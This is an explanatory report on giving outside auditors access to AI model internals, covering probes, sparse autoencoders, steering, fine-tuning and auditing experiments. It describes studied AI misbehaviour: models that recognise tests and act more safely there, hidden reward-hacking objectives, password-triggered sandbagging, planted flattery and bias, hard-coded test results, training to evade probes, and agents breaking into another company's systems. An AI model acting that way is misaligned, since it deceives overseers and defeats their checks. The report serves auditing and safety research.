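# Giving auditors access to the inside of AI systems as a condition of deployment

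## What it means to give an auditor access inside an AI system

Auditor access as a condition of deployment is the proposal that a developer should put a high-stakes AI system into use only if accountable outside auditors have been able to examine its weights, internal computations and training records. People would then rely on the auditors' findings as they now rely on the developer's own published account.

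An auditor is an outside person or body that examines an AI system or its developer against stated claims or criteria and is accountable for the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on the leading developers, reports that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. With access to the inside of a language model, an auditor could also examine what happens there when someone types a question.

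### One prompt, from text to reply

Suppose an engineer asks a language model used as a coding assistant, "Did you run the tests?" The model first splits the text into tokens, which are often shorter than a word. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation", which may become "com", "put" and "ation". The model then looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of typically several thousand numbers.

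The vectors then pass through the model's layers, which number in the dozens in a large model. Each layer mixes information between positions in the text, so the vectors for "the tests" can include information from an earlier line of the conversation. The layer also transforms the vector at each position by multiplying it by large tables of numbers and applying a simple nonlinear function. Training sets the numbers in those tables, called weights, and they then stay the same for every prompt. The vectors that the layers compute are called activations, and they differ from prompt to prompt. Weights and activations together are the model's internals.

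After the last layer the model computes one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is. When T is near zero, the software almost always picks the highest-scoring token. The software draws a token, say "Yes", adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one, until the reply reads "Yes, all of them passed." The engineer cannot tell from this reply whether the model ran anything. Auditors want to see the activations behind the reply in large part because they may hold information that the reply leaves out.

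### What an auditor can do with internals

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that someone trains on activations to detect a property. To build one for lies, an auditor collects replies already known to be honest or false, records the activation vector h at a chosen layer for each, and fits a vector of coefficients w and a constant b so that

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

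comes out near 1 for lies and near 0 for honest replies. The coefficients pick out a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far h lies along it. If p were 0.9 for "Yes, all of them passed", the auditor would have a reason to check the logs. It would not prove a lie, since the probe learns whatever separated the two piles of examples, and that could be topic or length. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained somewhat richer probes, small neural networks of 1,200 to 30,000 parameters, to spot lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They used between 100 and 3,000 queries per model. The probe is tiny next to the model it reads; the scarce ingredient is often the labelled examples.

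A probe finds only what the auditor thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder searches more openly. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. In a common version it computes f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e), the strength of each entry (ReLU turns negative values into zero), and then rebuilds the activation as ĥ = W_d f + b_d. Training minimises

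‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁,

the rebuilding error plus a penalty that pushes most of the strengths to zero. Researchers call the entries features. An auditor looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a label, perhaps "claims about finished work". The label is a guess from examples. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) passes on a warning from recent evaluation work that readable labels need downstream tests and controls before anyone treats them as explanations.

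An auditor can test such a guess by changing the activations and watching the effect. In an ablation, the auditor sets part of the model to zero, or to its average value, and sees how the behaviour changes. In path patching, the auditor copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Steering adds a chosen direction v to the activations, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength and a negative α suppresses the direction. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic suppressed internal representations related to evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that someone is testing it, in two of its own models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic found some increase in certain forms of misaligned behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to have the same controls. Such interventions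 give better evidence of cause than a probe does, although a strong enough intervention can also damage the model in ways unrelated to the hypothesis.

Bucknall and Trager point out that a researcher can train a probe without viewing the exact activation values, and can ablate a component without knowing its previous values.

Fine-tuning goes further and changes the weights. The auditor trains the model on a new, usually small, set of examples and tests the altered copy. Safety training may teach a model to refuse a request without removing the underlying ability. A short round of training on compliant answers can then reveal that ability. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, count this search for dormant capabilities among the main advantages of deeper access. Fine-tuning also gives the auditor an idea of what a customer or a thief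 could turn the model into after release.

### Four kinds of access

Casper and colleagues took the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software and security testing and added a fourth, outside-the-box, for everything that surrounds the model.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and sees outputs, nothing else | Sends thousands of requests for help with fraud and counts the replies that comply |
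| Grey-box | Also sees some inner information, such as output probabilities or selected activations | Sees that "Yes" had a probability of 0.51 and "No" 0.47 |
| White-box | Reads, and usually modifies, weights and activations, directly or through a controlled interface | Trains a lie probe on a middle layer, then suppresses the direction it found |
| Outside-the-box | Sees training data, code, logs, internal test results and documents, and talks to staff | Searches the training data for the questions of a test on which the developer reports a high score |

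In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) describe black-box access as roughly what anyone has with ChatGPT or Google Search. They argue that every auditor should have at least this much access, because it works on any kind of system and lets the auditor attribute the outputs to the system itself. They also accept that it has blind spots, which other researchers consider disqualifying for serious audits. In practice, an auditor's level of access tends to depend on the institution they work for. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes internal teams that may have full white-box access and external researchers who often have only black-box access.

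The fourth kind of access is independent of the other three rather than a level above them. An auditor could have a complete copy of the weights without knowing anything about the training data, or read every training log without ever running the model.

The borders between the first three are less clear than their names suggest. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can indirectly run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its parameters. They class it as a very light grey, although their own comparison shows that it permits every other white-box technique. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes limited access to hidden activations as grey-box, whereas Apollo Research treats access to activations as part of white-box access. Both taxonomies class fine-tuning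 as white-box, although OpenAI offered a form of it to ordinary users of its 2020 language model, GPT-3. An agreement that promises "grey-box access" therefore leaves the auditor's access largely undefined unless it lists the operations the auditor may perform. Proposals for numbered access levels are attempts to supply such lists.

### Why a chain of thought is not internals

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is part of the model's output, because the model produces it token by token through the same sampling as the reply. Charnock and colleagues therefore place it under black-box access. A chain of thought can also omit relevant facts, as when a model writes "The user wants to know about the tests" but doesn't mention that it skipped them.

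Anthropic's examination of Mythos Preview provides some evidence of such a gap. Anthropic found evaluation awareness in the model's written reasoning at a rate of 0.8%. According to Apollo Research, it also used probes and a tool that turns activations into text, and found awareness that the model had not put into words at a rate of 6.5%. The second figure is only an estimate, because it depends on how well those tools read the activations.

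A model's written reasoning affects what it does next. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. When the researchers removed remarks about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%; when they inserted such remarks, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor should want to read the chain of thought, and if possible edit it, which standard black-box access does not allow. However, access to the chain of thought does not replace access to the model's activations.

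### Three things that "publication" can mean

The proposal sets examination by auditors against reliance on what a developer publishes, and people use that word for quite different acts.

The most common is the developer's own report, usually a system card or model card, which describes a model, the tests the developer ran on it and the risks it found. The developer chooses what to include. This is a limited form of outside-the-box access, and Casper and colleagues contrast such reports with comprehensive documentation from training and testing.

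A developer may also publish interpretability research, which examines a model's internals to work out what it represents and how it produces its outputs. These papers can contain findings about a commercial model, but the researchers choose the questions, and a paper about one mechanism makes no general claim that the system is safe to deploy. Outsiders can rarely repeat the work on the same model. Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 AI safety papers in 2023. Of the 25 on interpretability, 14 studied models that the researchers or their own organisation had built, nine studied open-source models, two combined several types of access, and none relied solely on a commercial interface.

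Releasing the weights is publication in a much stronger sense, because anyone with the hardware can then probe, steer and fine-tune the model. Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek are well-known model families with released weights, and Goyal and colleagues could run their lie-detection experiments because the four models they used were also open. Release gives the public more access to a model's internals than most auditors of closed models get. But it need not include the training data or the internal test results, and it makes nobody responsible for examining the model. The developer also cannot take the weights back.

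### Evaluation, audit and inspection

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. Asking a model 500 chemistry questions and scoring the answers is an evaluation, whoever does it. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, in order to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Assurance here means how much justified confidence the audit gives in a claim. An audit normally includes evaluations, but an evaluation with no claim or standard to test against and no one accountable for the conclusion is not an audit.

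The term "third-party" has different meanings in different papers. Cen and Alur reserve it for auditors whom the audited organisation has not hired, such as regulators and journalists, and call hired outsiders "external". *Frontier AI Auditing* also applies "third-party" to organisations that work under contract with the developer.

Regulators inspect under legal powers. Cen and Alur note that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives national data protection authorities broad authority to run compliance tests. An auditor without such powers sees only what the developer agrees to show. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had seven questions fixed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and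 that OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Some studies of access cover only voluntary arrangements. For example, RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, studied access for evaluation companies and independent researchers but not for regulators or law enforcement.

### Where "structured access" comes from

Most plans for giving auditors access without a copy of the model go back to Toby Shevlane's paper *Structured access* (2022), which is mainly about users. Instead of releasing a system openly, developers who feared misuse could keep control of it and offer users "controlled, arm's length interactions", as OpenAI did with GPT-3. They had to restrict how people used the system and stop them from modifying or reverse-engineering it to get around the restrictions.

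Shevlane had already outlined the step towards auditors in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a short summary of the argument. Shevlane asked whether researchers could study a model's inner workings without receiving its parameter values. They would submit code and get back results, much as some analysts work with private health records. Shevlane also suggested that governments could require developers of widely deployed models to let outsiders study them. Bucknall and Trager turned this into a specification for a "research API", an interface that would give trusted researchers and auditors the minimum access their work requires. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) listed fine-tuning, activations and information about training among what outside scrutineers may need, and *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) argued for "privileged structured access" for academics. By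 2026 Charnock and colleagues were using the term for the conditions under which outside evaluators test a model before release, and that autumn companies began to sign agreements for deeper access of this kind.

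## Deciding whether published information is enough

People who approve, buy or regulate an AI system usually start with what its developer has published, and for many purposes that is enough. A school that wants to know which languages a chatbot supports doesn't need to look at the model's activations. Safety claims are harder to judge from published information, because a mistake can do serious harm and the developer has a stake in the answer. People who want auditors to have access give several reasons for not relying on publication in such cases. These reasons differ in strength, and some are equally good reasons for developers to publish better information.

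### What a reader can check

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, looked for ways AI developers could make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that people can support or undermine with evidence and argument. They compared AI with aviation, where passengers trust the technologies, laws and institutions that surround the industry rather than a manufacturer's publicity about safety. AI developers had published ethical principles, but outsiders could rarely tell whether the companies acted on them.

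Developers now publish much more than principles, but outsiders still cannot check most of it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of whether they disclose particular information. The average score was 40.69. Twelve companies published results of capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) reported tests for risks when they released their models, but outsiders could repeat only IBM's. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a reader cannot rule out that a high-scoring model was trained on some of the answers.

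Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, published a score sheet for OpenAI's model o3 that illustrates what detail is missing. In this *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the first 29 indicators cover training data and computing power. OpenAI earned one point on them, for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. OpenAI said its processing of training data included "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks". The scorers gave no point for this because it does not explain what the filtering consists of. An auditor with outside-the-box access could ask for the filter's code and a sample of the text it removed.

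The average score fell from 58 in the 2024 index to 40.69 in 2025, but this is weak evidence that companies have become more secretive, because Wan and colleagues had rewritten the test. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and some of the others had been made stricter. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* includes the same caution, despite its title. Better evidence of a retreat is that only seven companies submitted their own reports for the 2025 index, down from 14 the year before. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, also disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

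IBM scored 95, with every available point on training data and compute, so publication does not have to fall short. Wan and colleagues conclude that the differences between companies mostly reflect how much priority each gives to transparency. They also see why a company might publish good capability results but withhold a risk assessment. The results help to sell the model, while the assessment could help someone who later sues. Disclosure rules could change those incentives, so selective disclosure is an argument for such rules. However, the index awards points for disclosing information, and its team worked from public documents and the companies' own reports, so a company could earn the point for the size of its training data with a wrong figure. The argument for auditors is that somebody has to compare the published statement with the company's records.

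### Interpretability findings on a closed model

Checking is harder when a developer publishes research on the internals of its own closed model. Suppose the researchers report a feature that becomes active when the model deceives a user. Readers see the examples the researchers selected, but they cannot test whether the feature also responds to novels about liars, because they cannot run the model and record its activations.

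Brundage and colleagues wrote that an interpretability method should give its user enough insight into how the model makes its predictions, and that its explanations should be faithful to what the model computes. Faithfulness is hard to establish even with full access, since there is usually no independent record of the right explanation. If people could already predict the model's behaviour in all circumstances, they would not need the method. Brundage and colleagues warned that clear but misleading explanations could produce "unjustified trust".

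They also made a forecast that anticipates the proposal for access as a condition of deployment. They expected interpretability to become a key part of audits in areas where an AI system could harm people's rights or welfare. They predicted that certain applications would eventually be "gated" on giving auditors an adequate intuition about the model's behaviour, and noted that regulated fields such as finance already worked this way. They did not expect this everywhere, because a long record of good performance or a large loss of privacy could reduce the need for an interpretable model.

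The condition in the forecast is harder to meet than access, because an auditor may receive every activation a model computes and still not understand why the model behaves as it does. A developer can meet an access-only rule today, but a rule that requires understanding could keep a system off the market until the methods improve. Anyone who cites the 2020 report in support of an access rule should say which of the two they want.

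Outsiders can learn something about a closed model from public research by testing a published method on an open model, since the results sometimes carry over. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, using full access to an open model. But outsiders cannot confirm a statement about one particular model, such as "we found no sign of hidden goals", without access to that model itself.

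### The case against judging a model by its outputs

A sceptical reader could ignore the developer's reports and test the product, but Casper and colleagues argue that this level of access, known as black-box access, is not enough for a rigorous audit.

An AI system has far too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all. If a tester draws 1,000 prompts at random from ordinary use and sees no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate p is below about 0.3%, because (1 − p)^1000 falls to 0.05 when p is about 0.003. At that rate, a service that answers ten million prompts a day could still fail 30,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble the prompts that cause trouble. Someone who has planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour, will choose a trigger that ordinary prompts do not contain.

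The choice of test prompts can also bias the results, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without repairing the underlying fault. A black-box tester also cannot study the parts of a system separately. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it, and the difference matters to anyone who will use the model without the filter. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because the explanations language models give tend not to match their actual reasoning.

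Casper and colleagues illustrate the advantage of white-box access with sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box tester might hold many conversations in which the user claims to be conservative or liberal and compare the answers. A tester with white-box access could try to train a probe that detects which the user claimed to be. If no probe could do so, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adapt its answers to the user's politics.

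The example is persuasive but narrower than it first appears. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, and the model may not use it. If one probe fails, a better one might succeed. Casper and colleagues describe access as necessary but not sufficient for a rigorous audit. They argue mainly from what each kind of access makes possible, and experiments that directly compare levels of access are a separate body of evidence.

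### The case for black-box access

Cen and Alur accept many of these limits but still regard black-box access as the right starting point, partly because other kinds of information reveal less about a system's behaviour than people expect. Developers can train very different models from the same data, or with the same training procedure, so an auditor who has only the data or the procedure cannot conclude how the finished system will act. When the social media platform X published the structure of its recommendation algorithm without the trained parameters, the public learned that about half of a user's feed came from accounts the user followed, but could not work out the system's precise behaviour.

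Querying the finished model avoids this problem. It also exposes few trade secrets and little private data, and costs less than the alternatives. The auditor does not have to redesign the test when a developer changes the model's architecture. Stronger access has its own risks, because the more an auditor receives, the closer they come to being able to rebuild the system.

Black-box access is enough for some rules. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to obtain an annual bias audit from an independent auditor. The audit compares the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio is 0.67 regardless of how the tool works internally. The auditor can measure this disparity without white-box access, though such access might help the vendor correct it.

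To decide when an auditor needs more, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. Let f be the system and g(f) the amount by which it exceeds a legal limit, so that f complies when g(f) ≤ 0. For a hiring tool, g(f) could be the difference between two groups' selection rates minus the largest difference the rule allows. An auditor who presumes compliance tests

H₀: g(f) ≤ 0 against H₁: g(f) > 0,

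and reports a violation only when the evidence is strong enough to reject H₀. The auditor first fixes the acceptable probability of rejecting H₀ when the system in fact complies. The remaining question is whether the available evidence gives a good chance of rejecting H₀ when the system does not comply. If queries alone cannot provide that chance, the auditor needs further information.

Under this framework, the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Random queries have almost no chance of exposing a well-hidden backdoor, so Cen and Alur's test would call for more than black-box access in that case. A reasonable number of queries is enough to detect differences in selection rates.

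The framework also shows that under a presumption of compliance, an employer gains by handing over as little data as possible, because the auditor cannot reject H₀ on weak evidence. Swapping the hypotheses makes the auditor presume a violation until the evidence rules it out, which gives the employer a reason to open its records. A rule that makes deployment depend on an audit can place the burden of proof on the developer in the same way. Failing to reject H₀ also does not confirm it, so "we found no evidence of dangerous behaviour" in a system card is a weaker claim than "the model does not behave dangerously".

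### Models that recognise tests

All such testing assumes that the system behaves in the test as it does in use. Cen and Alur consider this consistency a particular strength of AI audits. They say that people in an audit of ordinary hiring can misreport their preferences, whereas the results of black-box AI audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice.

That guarantee does not hold in general for current language models. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an OpenAI training run. Since o3 took covert actions less often when its reasoning mentioned a test, a model that recognises more of its tests could look safer in them without having become safer. The increase comes from a single run, and a model may recognise a test without behaving any differently. Even so, it is reason enough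 to expect anyone who relies on test results alone to justify doing so.

Cen and Alur's final section lists guaranteeing that audit evidence reflects the deployed system as a topic for future work. Treating this as an open problem is the more defensible position, because a program that scores job applications has little opportunity to distinguish a realistic test from normal work, while a language model that can read and reason about its whole situation has much more.

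Reading the chain of thought is a partial remedy, because a tester may notice when the model mentions a test. But in September 2026 OpenAI stated that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is harder to monitor. This strengthens the case for letting auditors examine activations, although it does not show that examining them would work.

### Why not publish everything?

If readers cannot check what a developer tells them, the developer could release the weights so that anyone can check. But if the model has dangerous capabilities, release gives those capabilities to everyone who can run it. Safety training offers limited protection because anyone with the weights can remove most of it by fine-tuning. A few auditors can look for the same weakness through a controlled interface without giving the model to anyone else.

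The strength of this argument depends on the model, and it is weak for a hiring tool. It also does not justify secrecy about facts that would not help anyone cause harm. Wan and colleagues suggest other motives for secrecy, including avoiding copyright lawsuits over training data and protecting a competitive advantage. Outsiders cannot easily tell which motive applies. Auditors can also leak information, but Casper and colleagues think safeguards could reduce this risk to about the level that a developer's own employees pose.

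Detailed findings raise a similar question. In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn, who also worked on the paper by Casper and colleagues, and Lawrence Chan discussed research that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network. They worried that understanding networks better may also help people build more capable ones. In their view, whether to publish depends on how much a piece of work helps to make AI safe compared with how much it advances capabilities. They proposed publishing most low-risk work widely and circulating riskier work first among a few trusted people and organisations. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had argued that spring that researchers should keep their work closed if it could significantly advance the frontier of capabilities.

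The argument for openness is that other researchers can find mistakes and build on the results, and a small trusted circle is worse at both. The 2023 debate was about research methods, while an auditor's findings concern a specific product. Working instructions for getting past a model's safeguards are dangerous, at least until the developer fixes the fault. A finding that the safeguards fail in 3% of attempts is much less dangerous, and the public has a stronger claim to it. Hobbhahn and Chan's trusted circle, like auditor access, limits who sees the details, but its members need not report to anyone.

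### What an auditor adds

An auditor has accepted duties, whereas a reader who finds an error in a system card is free to write about it or do nothing. Casper and colleagues take as their model financial auditing, where contracts contain confidentiality clauses and the terms of an engagement specify what the auditor must protect. In the United States, auditors registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board must follow common standards, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricts conflicts of interest. Because of these duties, a company can show an auditor records that it would not publish, and others can hold the auditor responsible for careless work.

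The comparison describes what AI auditing could become. As of January 2024, Casper and colleagues found no widely adopted norms for conducting AI audits, so an auditor could sign a confidentiality agreement and still have no common standard to follow.

Auditors can also ask questions that the developer never asked, or never wanted to answer in public. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook's News Feed algorithm. Around 2017, one of its objectives gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts, which amplified emotional content. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have led the company to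 reconsider. The auditor would have had to notice the weighting and think to ask about its effects.

Some evidence suggests that companies disclose more when outsiders question them. After Wan and colleagues sent companies their first scores, the companies clarified, corrected or otherwise updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by an average of 9.71 points from the first version to the last. The team had no access to models or internal records, but it had a list of precise questions and planned to publish the scores. Access becomes important when someone has to check a company's answer, or when the company has never looked for the answer itself.

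A private audit can also leave the public worse informed. If the published result is only that a system passed, other researchers cannot criticise the test. Casper and colleagues warn, about black-box audits in particular, that a poor audit may create unjustified trust and help a developer to appear responsible. A superficial white-box audit could do as much harm, perhaps more, because examining a system's internals sounds thorough.

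Public access brings in people no one would have thought to appoint as auditors. Casper and colleagues mention researchers who searched widely used training datasets and found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. An appointed audit team might have found it too if its contract had covered the question, but the independent researchers did not have to negotiate a contract. Public access also helps improve audit methods. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers outside industry struggle to develop better ones when they lack access and resources.

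### When one can replace the other

Auditor access can replace publication when the public needs a reliable answer but has little need for the material behind it. For example, if a developer claims that its training data did not contain the questions from a medical exam its model did well on, an auditor can search the data and report the result without the developer having to publish licensed texts or private records. Similarly, an auditor can report whether the safeguards on a dangerous capability work without revealing how to defeat them, which people are better off not knowing.

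Published information can replace access when outsiders can use it to repeat the check. If a developer releases the weights together with the test code and prompts, any competent group can rerun the tests. Outsiders can check much less with the weights alone. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba released the weights of their models in the 2025 index, but their average score was 30, partly because they disclosed little about their training data. Checking where that data came from would still have required access to the companies' records.

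Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used. A finding of "no sign of deception" is weak evidence after 500 prompts but considerably stronger after a month of work with the weights. Only five of the 13 companies in the 2025 index named the outside parties they had contracted to assess risks. At a minimum, the public should learn who carried out the audit, what they could examine, how they tested it and what they could not see. Auditors and developers often dispute how much more the auditors may publish.

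Published information can help auditors decide what to examine. Casper and colleagues observe that auditors who know the results of a developer's internal tests can focus on what those tests didn't cover. Similarly, OpenAI's statement about GPT-6 Astra gives every auditor reason not to rely too heavily on the model's written reasoning, but only someone with access can find out how much that reasoning leaves out.

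## What controlled tests show about looking inside

Researchers can score an audit only if they already know the model's faults. To test whether deeper access improves audits, they therefore plant a fault in a model, or collect replies they know to be lies, and compare how well people or programs with different levels of access detect them.

### Anthropic's hidden-objective game

Anthropic ran an early test of this kind. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way training scores a model's answers. They then trained the model to conceal this objective and asked four teams that did not know the objective to investigate. Three of the teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues report that a team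 with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model through a programming interface did not.

The result supports deeper access, but it does not isolate the value of interpretability. The unsuccessful team had neither the weights nor the training data, and either could have made the difference. Sheshadri and colleagues modelled one of their training methods on this experiment, using documents that describe a behaviour to teach it to a model. An auditor who has such documents might find the behaviour by searching the text, without examining the model's activations. To separate the two explanations, the game would have needed a team with the weights but no training data. It also had only one model and one unsuccessful team, so differences in skill or luck could have affected the outcome.

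### Models that hide what they can do

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a harder auditing game with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. The game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), involved models that hide their abilities, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging. A model that deliberately fails a test of dangerous skills will look safer than it is.

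A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged, meaning they performed below their real ability unless the prompt contained a hidden password. Cedar did this on many tasks by imitating a much smaller model. Oak did it only on hacking exercises, and its password was two-space indentation, instead of the usual four, in the description of its tools. The other three models were harmless, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. A blue team of similar size had to decide which models were sandbagging.

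In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply deception probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three harmless models, failed to flag Cedar, and said it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

The probes had pointed to Cedar. Its deception scores were higher than those of a small, trusted comparison model on many tasks, and no other model showed such a consistent rise. But the blue team gave the probes little weight because it could not establish that they were detecting deception. Double negatives set off the probes on Baobab, a harmless model, as well as on Oak, and Oak's deception scores did not rise even when the team told it to underperform. After the game, the researchers confirmed that Cedar's scores were higher when it was sandbagging than when they supplied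 the password, which a real auditor would not have had.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It fine-tuned a model on one correct answer to a test question, then measured how much the model's score on that test improved. Cedar improved so much that the team raised its estimated probability of sandbagging from 25% to 96%. However, harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained ten percentage points on a set of difficult science questions, and the team continued to suspect it. The team also ran out of time to train on the hacking exercises, the only tests on which Oak underperformed, and cleared Oak. Later analysis showed that training on a single hacking example would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The team's final score was two out of five.

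The blue team's most effective method relied on fine-tuning, which an auditor can do without interpreting any activations. Its success is therefore evidence for letting auditors modify a model, but only weak evidence that interpretability helps them.

The rules also favoured the probes, because the red team could train its models to fool the black-box monitoring it expected but could not train them against white-box detectors. Earlier research had shown that training against white-box detectors can work, so a dishonest developer who knew the auditors' probes might train a model to evade them. Taylor and colleagues suggest, though, that real sandbagging may be easier to catch than the sandbagging in their test if a model has to reason about it in writing. They could not estimate detection rates because they had only one blue team and ten models, five of them from a practice round. In that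 round, where the red team made only a token effort, black-box methods caught one of the two sandbagging models and raised some suspicion of the other, without flagging any harmless model.

### AuditBench: many models and an automated auditor

Games with human players are expensive, and players who have learned the answer cannot play again. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could repeat the same investigation many times. They made 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B by combining 14 planted behaviours with two ways of teaching each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it. The behaviours included flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

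The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses at the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if another language model judged that any guess was correct. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The three most effective tools were black-box. The first gave the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. The second made the model write the user's next message (53.2%), and the third forced it to begin its reply with chosen words (51.6%). A helper model wrote varied prompts for each tool. Without the helper, all three techniques succeeded about 35% of the time, no better than ordinary chat.

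White-box tools had mixed effects. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five, including sparse autoencoders, steering and activation oracles (language models that describe activations in words). On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confession, the tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Where the training against confession was stronger, they lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

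Some individual cases were more encouraging. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. In one version, the agent found this in one run out of 16 with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features related to AI governance. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with two of the black-box tools, so even here it did not need access to the model's internals.

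A tool can also produce the right evidence without helping the auditor. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models admitted to misconduct they had not been trained in, and the agent followed these false leads.

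AuditBench is good evidence that access to internals does not automatically improve an audit, but it compares particular tools as well as levels of access. The agent could give the helper model a hint about which prompts to write, whereas the sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle worked from 50 fixed, generic prompts that may never have triggered the behaviour. A skilled person might also make better use of the same output than a small, fast model did. The best black-box tools require control over the raw text entering the model, which an ordinary chat product does not offer.

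The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Raw-text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents, the kind of text this method tends to reproduce. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. An auditor of a commercial model won't usually know which of these groups the model most resembles.

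### Detecting lies

Detecting whether a particular reply is a lie is a narrower task than searching for any hidden behaviour, and probes have done better on it. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim compared white-box and black-box detectors in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (2026), and Goyal and colleagues summarise the result as a weak advantage for the white-box probes. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage with probes, describes the direct comparisons as mixed. In several studies, probes matched or beat black-box monitors, for instance at detecting false answers to unsafe requests. The paper cites the AuditBench agent as a case where white-box methods did not help.

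One reason for the disagreement is that there are different kinds of lies. Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues assembled *Liars' Bench* (2026), a collection of lies and honest replies from open models in several situations. For some of these, they first established what the model believed by asking it the same question in a neutral way. In one situation, a user who claims to be planning a cyberattack asks whether the model knows the answer to a technical question. The reply "I don't know" reads the same whether or not it is true. Existing detectors systematically failed on some types of lies, especially those that can't be identified from the transcript alone. Those are also the cases in which an auditor has most reason to want access to the model's internals.

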